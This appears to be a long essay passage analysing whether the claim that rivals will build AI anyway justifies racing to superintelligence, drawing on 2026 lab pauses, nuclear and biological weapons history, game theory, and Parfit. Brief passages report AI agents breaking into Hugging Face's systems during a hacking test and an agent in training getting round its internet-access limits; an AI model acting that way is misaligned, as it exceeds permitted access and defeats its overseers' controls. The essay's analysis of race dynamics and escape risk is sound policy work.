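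A country can compete hard in AI without racing to superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, found that China was not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They did not see the secrecy and controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied the rhetoric of the AI race and concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues added that some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be inflating the threat, and that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. They compared this with earlier cases in which groups with inside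 information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated foreign dangers.

American officials might have been right about China even if nobody in Beijing had said anything about a race, since a government with a secret programme would keep quiet about it. Rendall and colleagues cited a contrary NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Still, someone who cites a Chinese race as the reason for an American one needs evidence that the Chinese one exists, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's work suggests that much of what people take for evidence is Americans repeating each other.

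In the 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander called China's strategy "fast follow". By his account, which he said came mostly from personal conversations, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in making chips. Until then it accepts that its models will lag by a year or two, and it hopes to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. Alexander inferred that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, because such a lag would terrify them if they did. He noted one prominent exception, Liang Wenfeng, who runs the developer DeepSeek.

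If Alexander is right, "China will go on building AI if we stop" is true, but "China will go on racing to superintelligence if we stop" is false or at least premature. Anyone defending a race to superintelligence needs the second claim, but evidence of Chinese robots and data centres supports only the first.

American rhetoric could make the second claim true. Rendall and colleagues warned that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire general AI. That year Amodei wrote that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and called the result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman observed that passages like these give Chinese and Russian leaders clear reason to fear for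 their security. A Chinese official who wanted money for a superintelligence programme could cite them to argue for it.

### Following and copying

How far a rival would get without us also depends on how much it learns from us. Amodei estimated in November 2026 that American companies at the frontier are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Alexander described a somewhat larger gap a year earlier.

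Some of the followers' progress comes from the leaders' own models. Through distillation, developers can train a model on the answers of any other model that the public can use. mtslive's newsletter article *America First* pointed to a tension between two public claims by American companies, that Chinese laboratories depend on copying American models and that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down. If the first claim is true, slowing the American companies alone might slow everyone, even without a treaty.

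The article's example was Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Moonshot. The article's author thought the model clearly borrowed something from American models, but he didn't think copying alone explained it. Chinese laboratories have also invented techniques that American ones now use, and they work with less computing power. mtslive called the whole argument speculation and asked for the share of each foreign model's ability that derives from American models, a figure nobody has yet produced.

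If the leaders paused, followers could keep catching up for a while by learning from the models already on sale. Suppose a follower is nine months behind and keeps up its usual speed. A six-week pause would cut its lag to seven and a half months. If the pause continued, the follower would draw level nine months after it began and have nothing left to copy. For anyone who fears being overtaken, the important question is whether the follower would then go further. Mowshowitz doubted that China would push the frontier far by itself, and thought the United States had other ways of managing the danger.

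Leading developers can limit what their rivals learn from them. One commenter on the forum LessWrong believed that Chinese companies had started to fall behind in 2026 because OpenAI and Anthropic had made distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, harder. This is one commenter's impression, but if he is right, the leading developers had been helping their rivals keep up and had some power to stop.

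Chips are a clearer case. Alexander estimated that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, and wrote that Chinese developers trained their best-known models mainly on American chips that they had stockpiled or smuggled in. He cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if smuggling stopped, and 10 times as much if it continued at the usual rate. It would add only about twice as much if American companies could sell advanced chips to China directly. He estimated that the safety laws then under discussion would add only 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model.

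He complained that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules say such rules would lose the race, yet also support selling the chips. According to Rendall and colleagues, the American government has since repeatedly loosened its controls and allowed Nvidia, the leading chip designer, to ship a highly capable chip, the H200, to China under certain conditions. A defender of the sales could reply that they discourage China from making its own chips, though Alexander thought this had never worked before. An official who approves the sales and then cites Chinese progress as a reason to hurry is in much the same position as the parents who sold the van.

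### What rivals did during the pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some work in 2026, which makes it possible to see what their rivals did in the meantime. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's autonomous AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. OpenAI wrote in its post *Path to Astra* that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

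Other companies kept releasing models. 9to5Mac reported that Musk's company released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek published a test model on 21 August. But Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It was probably reacting to the break-in and to similar incidents of its own rather than to OpenAI's pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei urged every leading developer to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it.

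OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got round the limits on its internet access on 20 September, and that OpenAI then paused other work in which its most capable models use tools. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for October. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, counted four new models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

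Anthropic then announced its own delay on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei said the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to let Anthropic improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) added that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees away from work on more capable models.

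Critics doubted that the delay meant much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or would see the new one. The writer still thought the company had really delayed something, because it had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. He also noted that Anthropic had released two new models on 9 November. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway.

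Rivals went on during these months, but this doesn't show that they go on because of, or despite, another company holding back. A company that releases a model in November has usually been working on it for much of the year, so the release is little evidence of how it responded to a pause in September. Google could have known of Anthropic's delay from the prospectus about three weeks before its last release, which was enough time to bring a launch forward but not to start a new model. We also don't know what any of these companies would have done if OpenAI and Anthropic had not paused.

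We would learn more from decisions rivals make after they hear of a pause, such as when to start a training run, how many chips to order, or whether to move engineers to safety work. By early December, rivals had had only days to react to Amodei's announcement. A pause with a planned end date also gives them little reason to change course. If a competitor says it will resume work in January, for example, rivals that expect it to keep its word will plan for that.

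The pauses count against the claim that a developer loses its place if it stops even briefly. OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run.

Tech Trenches reported an earlier, longer episode in which Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. It also reported that Amodei later said the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, competitors kept advancing during those four months. But Anthropic was withholding a finished model, not pausing its work, and its rivals had good reason to expect more models from it. Nobody has yet tried a long pause that competitors could verify, so we don't know how they would respond to one.

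### Two weapons programmes

Governments have checked, over longer periods, whether a rival was building the same technology. The United States built the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project, with British help, and many of the project's scientists joined because they shared Szilard's fear of a German bomb. But German officials had decided in 1942 against a full-scale effort. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one.

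Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Because he had worked on the bomb only to keep Hitler from using one unopposed, he asked to leave, and he was gone by the end of the year. He is usually described as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. The others stayed, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

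Forty years later, in an article called *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat tried to explain why his colleagues had not done the same. He thought the most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. The hope about Japan was a serious moral reason, but it was new. The work continued at full speed after the reason that had brought many of them to Los Alamos was gone.

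The Manhattan Project also helped to create the United States' next nuclear rival. In 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies, among them the physicist Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, later supplied details of the bomb's design. After the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, Stalin ordered a crash programme, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union might well have built a bomb eventually anyway. But an American who argued in 1949 that the country had to build more bombs because the Soviet Union was building them was citing a race that the project had helped to start.

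Biological weapons are the best historical case for the view that rivals will build a weapon even if one country stops. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced them and limited American work to defence, without waiting for the Soviet Union to agree. The United States destroyed its stocks, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme. From 1973 Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise, employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

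An American official who warned in 1969 that the Soviet Union would keep developing biological weapons would have been right, but that didn't mean the United States should continue too. Its nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, so it lost little by stopping. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, had also argued that poorer countries were learning from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Stopping the research kept it from helping them further, whatever the Soviet Union did. The case is less reassuring for AI if, as some people fear, the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest, because being second would then be far more dangerous than being second in anthrax.

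It is harder to say whether the American government helped make the warning true. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed that the American programme continued in secret. Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat and historian, later argued that American intelligence had encouraged this belief by feeding Soviet agents false reports of such a programme. Historians disagree about how much effect the reports had, and the Soviet military had its own reasons to want the weapons. The 1972 treaty did not provide for inspections, so Soviet officials who suspected the Americans of cheating could not easily find out that they were wrong.

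## Whether rivals can make the same argument

When Cohen gave his lectures in May 1991, Lithuania was trying to leave the Soviet Union, and Soviet troops had killed civilians in Vilnius four months earlier. In his example, the Soviet generals and the Lithuanian leaders each say that they will not back down, and that people will die unless the other side gives way. Neither argument is better than the other as a piece of reasoning.

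Cohen did not describe a conversation in which each side tried to show that the other's prediction *should* be false. The Lithuanians might have said that the Soviet Union annexed their country in 1940 after a secret deal with Nazi Germany, and that the Soviet parliament had condemned the deal in 1989. The generals might have pointed to the Russian minority in Lithuania. These reasons concern more than what each side will do if it does not get its way, so an outsider could compare them and find one side's better.

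AI developers who cite each other are predicting what their rivals will do, whereas the generals and the Lithuanians were predicting what they themselves would do. Each developer says it is responding to the others. If the developers offer no other argument, an outsider has nothing to compare between their cases.

### Each one's excuse is the other

Suppose A and B each defend racing only on the ground that the other is racing. By Cohen's definition, A's policy has a comprehensive justification only if B is justified in racing, and B is justified only if A is. Cohen did not discuss this circle, though it follows from his definition. Either both are justified or neither is, and we cannot tell which from this reasoning alone.

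Suppose two strangers at the door of a private party each tell the doorman that the other will vouch for him. They may both be guests or both be gatecrashers. The doorman can't find out which by asking them again, so he has to check the guest list.

Adding more racers does not remove the circularity. If A cites B, B cites C and C cites A, they are still all justified or all unjustified until one of them gives a reason of its own. Suppose C admits that it is racing for money, and that money does not justify the danger. Then B is relying on unjustified conduct, and therefore A is too. A and B may each still have an ordinary justification, as the parents do when they pay the kidnapper, but neither has a comprehensive one.

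We usually give the benefit of the doubt to people accused of a past wrong, but people who want to expose others to a danger normally have to give a reason first, as a company does when it wants to sell a new drug. A racer is in the company's position, so it would normally have to give a reason too, even though the circle does not prove it guilty of anything.

### A race with numbers

An invented example makes it easier to see what an independent reason would have to do. A estimates the risk of catastrophe as follows.

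| | B races | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | 20% | 10% |
| **A stops** | 25% | 2% |

A thinks B is careless, so A believes the risk is higher when B races alone than when both race. B thinks the same of A, and puts the risk at 10% if B races alone and 25% if A does.

If B races, A lowers the risk from 25% to 20% by racing too. If B stops, A lowers it from 10% to 2% by stopping too. B reasons in the same way, so this is an assurance game. Once both are racing, each can truthfully say that it is right to race because the other is racing, but each could defend stopping in the same way if both had stopped. So even if each is responding sensibly to the other, that doesn't show that they should accept a 20% risk when it would be 2% if both stopped.

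A does not need to be certain that B will stop. If *p* is the probability that B stops, the expected risk in percentage points is 25 − 23*p* if A stops and 20 − 10*p* if A races. The two are equal when *p* is 5/13, so A should stop if it thinks B is more than about 38% likely to stop. Katzke and Futerman made the same point about states in general. The worse a race is compared with mutual restraint, the less confident a state needs to be that its rival will hold back, so even inspections that are far from perfect could make restraint sensible.

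So far A has cared only about safety. Suppose it also wants to win, and we measure how much by the extra risk of catastrophe it would accept to be the only one with the technology. If it would accept 5 points, it treats racing alone as equivalent to a risk of 10 − 5 = 5%. That is still worse than the 2% risk if both stop, so the game is still an assurance game, but A will now stop only if it is more than 62.5% confident that B will too. If A would accept more than 8 points, it prefers racing alone to stopping together. If B does too, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

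Eight points is a lot. If the catastrophe is human extinction, an extra 8% risk amounts to about 650 million expected deaths. (With an enormous prize, the game changes again. If each has an even chance of winning when both race, and the prize is worth more than 36 points, each would rather have the race than have both stop, and there is no longer a dilemma.)

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at an assurance game. They assign a higher value to both sides stopping, because rivals that cooperate could also share safety research and agree on rules.

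### Would you stop if they stopped?

The size of the prize determines which game the racers are in, so we can ask each racer whether it would stop if its rivals stopped. A racer that says no can't use its rivals as an excuse, and has to defend wanting to win at the risk of harming everyone.

The question is about racers' own preferences, which they can report whatever anyone else does. Some will still refuse to answer because they think their rivals will never stop.

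A loses nothing by saying it would stop if its rivals did. Even if A has decided to race, it has a reason to say this, because B stopping would reduce the risk from 20% to 10%. We learn more if A says publicly which rivals would have to stop, for how long, and what evidence would satisfy it. B can then meet those conditions and see whether A stops.

Katzke and Futerman doubted that any promise between states would be binding when survival is at stake, and they put more trust in verification. They argued that a project to build superintelligence would need huge data centres, which satellites can detect, and would be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI. They noted that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites. They also took seriously the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare, which is that inspectors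 who see enough to catch a cheat may also see things that would help their own country in a war. Katzke and Futerman thought the danger of this race was great enough for states to accept some of that exposure.

A government that refuses inspections because they would reveal too much may still be sincere when it says it would stop. But it should be able to say what sort of inspection it would accept.

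### "We are the careful ones"

People usually try to break the symmetry by claiming to be more careful than their rivals. In the example, A and B both claim this, and they can't both be right.

| Who races | Risk according to A | Risk according to B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 20% | 20% |
| Only A | 10% | 25% |
| Only B | 25% | 10% |
| Neither | 2% | 2% |

The two rivals agree that the risk is 20% if both race and 2% if neither does, so they can agree to stop together without settling which of them is more careful.

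If there is no agreement to stop, whether A should race depends on whose opinion is right. If A gives B's opinion as much weight as its own, it will put the risk when only B races at 17.5%, halfway between their estimates of 25% and 10%. That is less than the 20% risk when both race, so A should stop even if B goes on. A's case for racing therefore depends on its confidence that it is the safer of the two, and it has to give that opinion more than twice as much weight as B's.

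People are not good judges of how they compare with others, or of disputes in which they have a side. In a 1981 study, the psychologist Ola Svenson asked students in Oregon and Stockholm how safely they drove compared with the rest of their group. In Oregon 88% put themselves in the safer half, and in Stockholm 77% did. In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of people the same papers from a Texas lawsuit about a motorcycle accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. When the participants knew their roles before reading the papers, 28% of the pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. Those who already had a side seem to have read the facts in its favour.

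The managers of an AI company have much more information and much more at stake than students who drive or negotiate for an experiment. Still, it's hard to see why having billions of dollars at stake would make anyone a fairer judge of his own carefulness. In Grace's article for Time, a person on thin ice bets that he can sprint more carefully than Bob, but Bob has probably made the same bet about him.

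A developer that thinks it is the most careful could still be right, just as some of the Oregon drivers who put themselves in the safer half were. But outsiders can't learn much from the claim, because they would hear it whether or not it was true. They could learn more from what the developer lets independent testers see, and from whether it has given up revenue to fix a problem that its rivals ignored. Developers could also list the weaknesses of their own case. When Babcock and her colleagues asked participants to do this before negotiating, the share of pairs that failed to agree fell from 35% to 4%.

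### Why well-meaning people start too many things

There is reason to distrust a confident developer even when vanity and money have not influenced it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that a group of unselfish and unbiased people will do harmful things too often if any one of them can act alone. In one of the paper's examples, twenty countries each consider cooling the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that it would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead. The country that acts has the most favourable of the twenty estimates, which is likely to be too favourable.

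They called this the **unilateralist's curse**, and a simple model shows how strong it can be. Suppose a plan would do one unit of harm, and each person judges its value with an independent random error whose standard deviation is also one unit. A single person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the plan is good. The chance that at least one of *N* people makes this mistake is 1 − 0.841ᴺ, which is about 50% for four people and 58% for five.

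One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples is Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who later left the Manhattan Project. In 1939 he realised that uranium might be made to explode, and at first he told nobody because he thought the discovery was a threat to mankind. Others may have kept quiet for the same reason. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues write that this set off the British bomb project, and that it is perhaps too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

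Their model assumes that a plan is equally good or bad whoever carries it out. A developer that claims to be the careful one rejects this assumption, because it thinks AI is safer in its own hands. But it can misjudge how safe AI would be in its hands. Suppose that five groups are each thinking of founding a laboratory, that each would in fact do one unit of harm, and that each judges its own case with the same random error as before. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is still 58%, and any group that does will have overrated itself.

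Bostrom and colleagues suggested that before acting alone, a person should imagine that everyone else in the same position has decided against it, and ask what those people might know. In one version of their model, each person should act only if the plan seems worth at least 0.54 units when two people could act, and at least one unit when four could. Someone who wants to found a laboratory because they think the existing ones are reckless could ask why other capable people who agree have not done so.

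The curse matters less once several laboratories are racing, because no single laboratory decides whether the race takes place. It matters again whenever one considers doing something the others have held back from, such as releasing a more dangerous kind of system. Laboratories also hire from one another and read the same research, so their errors are probably correlated. One is therefore less likely to act on a mistake the others have avoided, but their agreement is also weaker evidence that they are right.

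The same problem affects plans that need everyone to take part. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, and he has to stay. If a pause needs all five laboratories to join and would do one unit of good, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly think it harmful and refuse. A laboratory that is alone in rejecting a joint pause has as much reason to doubt its judgement as one that is alone in wanting to go faster.

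*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a blog post, objects that people who act without permission have often done good, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice. This is a fair objection to applying the advice everywhere. A society can usually tolerate a few bad inventions for the sake of the good ones because it can abandon the bad ones later, but it could not abandon one that had already caused the catastrophe.

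### When both sides may try to win

Rivals can sometimes use the same argument and both be right. Two chess players can each try to win without having to show that the other ought to lose. Two barristers can argue opposite sides of a case and both do their jobs properly. Their reasons are agent-relative, since each has his own side to serve. A government could say that it has a duty to protect its own citizens, that the rival government has the same duty to its people, and that each should respect the other for carrying it out.

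This is the best reply to the circle, because it gives each side its own reason to race. It would also let the race argument pass Cohen's test, because if B is justified in racing to protect its citizens, A can cite B's racing without relying on anything B should not be doing.

But chess players want to play, and both would lose something they value if someone cancelled the match. A barrister might be glad if the case were dropped, but someone with no interest in the outcome can explain why courts need lawyers on both sides. In the example with numbers, both racers would rather neither raced than both did, unless they value winning at more than 36 points of risk. Bystanders have every reason to agree, because the race puts them in danger too, while a chess match doesn't endanger its spectators.

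Katzke and Futerman gave an example in which a government's decision depends on its own point of view. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would lead to either a loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A state that cares above all about its own survival regards these outcomes as equally bad, so it takes the smaller risk and builds.

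The civil servant in Uruguay would do the sum differently. Suppose she thinks China would be three times as likely as the United States to lose control. If the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds superintelligence and a 30% chance that it then loses control, so the risk of catastrophe is 6%, compared with 10% if the United States builds. She may also dislike the 14% chance that China will build superintelligence, keep control of it and dominate the world. But even if she didn't mind American dominance at all, she would have to think Chinese dominance more than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe before she preferred that the United States build. The physicist Arthur Compton took a similar view of the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, saying it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

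A government might reply that its job is not to serve Uruguay, but Parfit raised an objection that applies even if governments are allowed to favour their own citizens.

### When everyone protects their own

Parfit pointed out, in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (Parfit 1979) and at greater length in *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984), that if everyone puts their own family or country first, all of those families or countries can end up worse off. He called a theory **directly collectively self-defeating** if, when everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person are certain to be achieved less well than if nobody had followed it. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal?*, treats this as one of the two most important kinds of self-defeat Parfit described.

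Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, explains the idea with one of Parfit's cases. Two parents can each save either their own child from a small harm or the other's child from a greater one. Whatever the other parent does, each can spare his own child the smaller harm by choosing to save that child. But if both do so, both children suffer the greater harm, and each parent has failed at what he was trying to do.

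Two governments that each value winning as much as a 10-point reduction in risk are in the same position. Each does better for its own citizens by racing, whatever the other does. When both race, the risk is 20%. Even after subtracting 5 points for an even chance of winning, the result is much worse for both populations than the 2% risk if neither raced.

Parfit's definition does not fit the assurance game, where governments that put their own citizens first won't necessarily do badly, because both could still stop. A government that cares only about its own people has sufficient reason to stop if it trusts its rival to do the same, so we don't need to revise anyone's morality.

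Parfit proposed revising ordinary morality in two ways to deal with the prisoner's dilemma. Ideally, everyone should do what would best achieve each person's aims. Since others may not cooperate, each person is required to do this only if enough others will. "Enough" means that those who cooperate do better than they would have if nobody had. Suppose that four of the five leading developers could make everyone safer by stopping, but if only three stopped, the other two would take over their work and make things worse. Each developer then has to stop if at least three others will.

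If a government has good reason to think its rival will keep racing regardless, Parfit's revised morality doesn't require it to stop alone. But it does require the government to stop if the rival will too, even when racing alone would be better for its own citizens. A government that rejects a verifiable offer to stop can't defend its refusal by citing its duty to protect its citizens, because the rival has the same duty to its own, and if both act on that duty by racing, both fail to protect them.

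A government might try to avoid this by making no moral claim at all. According to the encyclopedia article *Derek Parfit*, Parfit did not think collective self-defeat was fatal to the self-interest theory, which holds that each person has most reason to do whatever is best for himself. The New York Review of Books picked out his example of peasants on overcrowded land, where having more children can be better for each family but worse for each if they all do it. A peasant with a large family has still done what was best for himself, given what his neighbours did, which is all the self-interest theory requires. Parfit thought morality was different, because people are supposed to be able to follow it together.

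So a government that says it is only pursuing its national interest escapes Parfit's objection. But it then has no answer when the civil servant asks it to justify the danger to her. If it says it has a moral right or duty to put its citizens first, it gives her a justification, but it also has to accept that it should stop if its rival will.

Several philosophers have disputed Parfit's argument. Hammerton cites four, among them Arthur Kuflik and Kieran Setiya, who think that ordinary morality already contains rules or assumptions that prevent such cases. If they are right, Parfit's revisions are unnecessary, but a government that wants to race gains nothing, because the morality it appeals to would already require it to cooperate. Frank Jackson objected to a deeper part of the argument, Parfit's claim that we should look at the effects of what people do together as well as what each does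 alone. Someone who agrees with Jackson could hold that each government did right and that the result was unfortunate. This position is consistent, though people in danger from both governments may find it hard to accept.

A developer can fall into the same trap even if it only wants to avoid doing harm itself. Hammerton discusses a case from Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau in which Charlie and Debbie will each kill three children if untreated. Each has a drug that could reduce their own killings by one or the other person's by two. If each cares most about limiting their own killings, both will treat themselves, and each will kill two children. If they treat each other, each will kill only one. Similarly, two laboratories may each have a safety technique that would do more good in the rival's system than in their own. If both keep their techniques to themselves so that no disaster will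 be their fault, both systems will be more dangerous than if they had shared them.

### Political freedom

Real rivals differ from each other. A democracy and a dictatorship might build the same system for the same stated reason and then use it very differently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggested that someone defending racing on moral grounds could argue that liberal democracies are much less likely to abuse overwhelming power. The civil servant could accept this reason without being American, and so could many people who live under dictatorships, so it is the kind of independent reason that could break the circle.

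Fear of domination by a dictatorship justifies less than people often use it to justify. It gives A a stronger reason to race against a rival that is racing, but no reason to race against one that has stopped. Suppose the civil servant thinks that domination by a dictatorship would be as bad as another 10 points of risk, and that B is the dictatorship. If B races alone, she now counts the outcome as 35 points instead of 25. If both race and each has an even chance of winning, she counts it as 25 instead of 20. When B is racing, A's decision to race too is therefore worth 10 points to her, twice as much as before. But if both stop, nobody dominates anyone, and she still counts that outcome as 2. To favor racing against a rival that has stopped, she would have to think that domination by A was a benefit worth more than 8 points.

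Freedom also affects how much each side can trust the other. A government with no independent courts or free press can hide a programme more easily, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons after 1972. A democracy that doubts whether such a rival has stopped may be sincere, and it has good reason to insist on stricter inspections than it would need with another democracy. Outsiders can also check a claim to be careful more easily when it comes from a country where employees and journalists can contradict it.

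But free countries are not always careful. The United States tested nuclear weapons above ground in Nevada until 1962, and the fallout reached Americans who lived downwind.

Katzke and Futerman agreed that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, as long as the United States stayed democratic, but they doubted that it would if it won such a race. A system powerful enough to defeat any foreign army would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else at home, making a coup far more likely. The race would force them to build it quickly and in secret, so the public would have little say in how they could use it. This danger to democracy is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to race for democracy's sake, because it follows from the same assumption that makes winning seem so important, which is that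 the system would give its owner a decisive advantage. If the advantage were only modest, democracy at home would be in less danger, but free countries would also have less to fear from coming second.

Political freedom can't justify a race between companies in the same country, since the public would have the same courts and elections whichever company won. Grace wrote that for most of us it may not matter much if Meta beats Microsoft, although researchers and investors who want fame and fortune might care a lot. A company could answer that competition at home keeps the country ahead of dictatorships abroad. But a government that accepted this argument could still slow all its companies down together if the foreign rival agreed to do the same, and the companies couldn't object on grounds of political freedom.

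## What developers and governments have said, put to the test

Developers and officials have used the premise that rivals will build the technology anyway in emails, company policies and speeches since at least 2015. For each statement, we can ask who is speaking and to whom, whose choice makes the premise true, what the listener may ask in return, and what answer the speaker has given. Some of those answers changed a good deal during 2026.

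### From Google to China

In May 2015, Altman privately emailed Musk, a possible backer, to say that someone other than Google should develop AI first. He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he then ran, should begin "a Manhattan Project for AI". A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn start-up pay if the project succeeded. He added that they would "aggressively support all regulation".

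Neither Altman nor Musk controlled Google, so both could take its plans as given, just as the parents can take the kidnapper's plans as given. But Altman's premise was that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, which also treats his and Musk's own choices as given, although they did control those. The offer to support regulation was the most promising part of the email, because rules would have applied to Google as well as the new laboratory.

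Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will use as its models improve. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind. In version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, it dropped that promise for cases where it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others went on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. According to Time, Anthropic would still delay its work if its leaders thought it was ahead in the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

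The older chemist gave George much the same advice, and it may be correct. But the policy causes trouble if every developer adopts it. If two companies are three weeks apart, neither has a significant lead, so neither would pause, however worried both were. The policy is less likely to make anyone stop when the race is close, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a narrower clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The clause allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce publicly that it was relaxing its requirements, to check that doing so would not meaningfully add to the overall danger, and to remain more protective than the other developer. The clause depends on something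 a rival has already done, which outsiders can check more easily than a forecast.

Relaxing safeguards would add more to some dangers than to others. If a rival's model already gives anyone who asks instructions for making a nerve agent, a second model that does the same adds little. But if two systems each have an independent 5% chance of escaping their developers' control, the probability of at least one escape is 9.75%. The clause is therefore much easier to defend when the danger is a nerve agent than when it is an escape.

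In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January essay for general readers, Amodei (2026) used the premise twice. He argued that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast. He also argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, because the technology was so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement. These claims are about different people, so a reader could accept the one about authoritarian countries and still ask what Amodei had proposed to the other American chief executives.

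The White House has mostly cited competition with China. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 compared AI to the space race and said that the United States and its allies had to win. Two months earlier, the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if the United States paused and China didn't, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

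Vance's answer depends on what China would do, so a Chinese promise that Americans could verify ought to change it. Trump's doesn't depend on China in the same way, because if all that matters is winning, the United States has a reason to race even if China stops.

| Statement | Main audience | Whose choice makes the premise true | What a listener may ask | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's email, 2015 | Musk | Google's | Would you stop if Google did? | Altman offered to support regulation |
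| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Customers and regulators | The first rival to release without safeguards | Does a second unsafe system add to the danger? | OpenAI promised to check before relaxing anything |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Customers and regulators | Other developers' | Who decides that your lead is big enough to pause? | Anthropic's own leaders |
| Amodei's essay, January 2026 | General readers | Other companies', then authoritarian states' | Have you asked the other companies? | He proposed a plan to them in September |
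| Vance and Trump | American voters | China's, and partly America's own | Would you stop if China did? | Vance was unsure, and Trump refused to slow down |

### Free to stop

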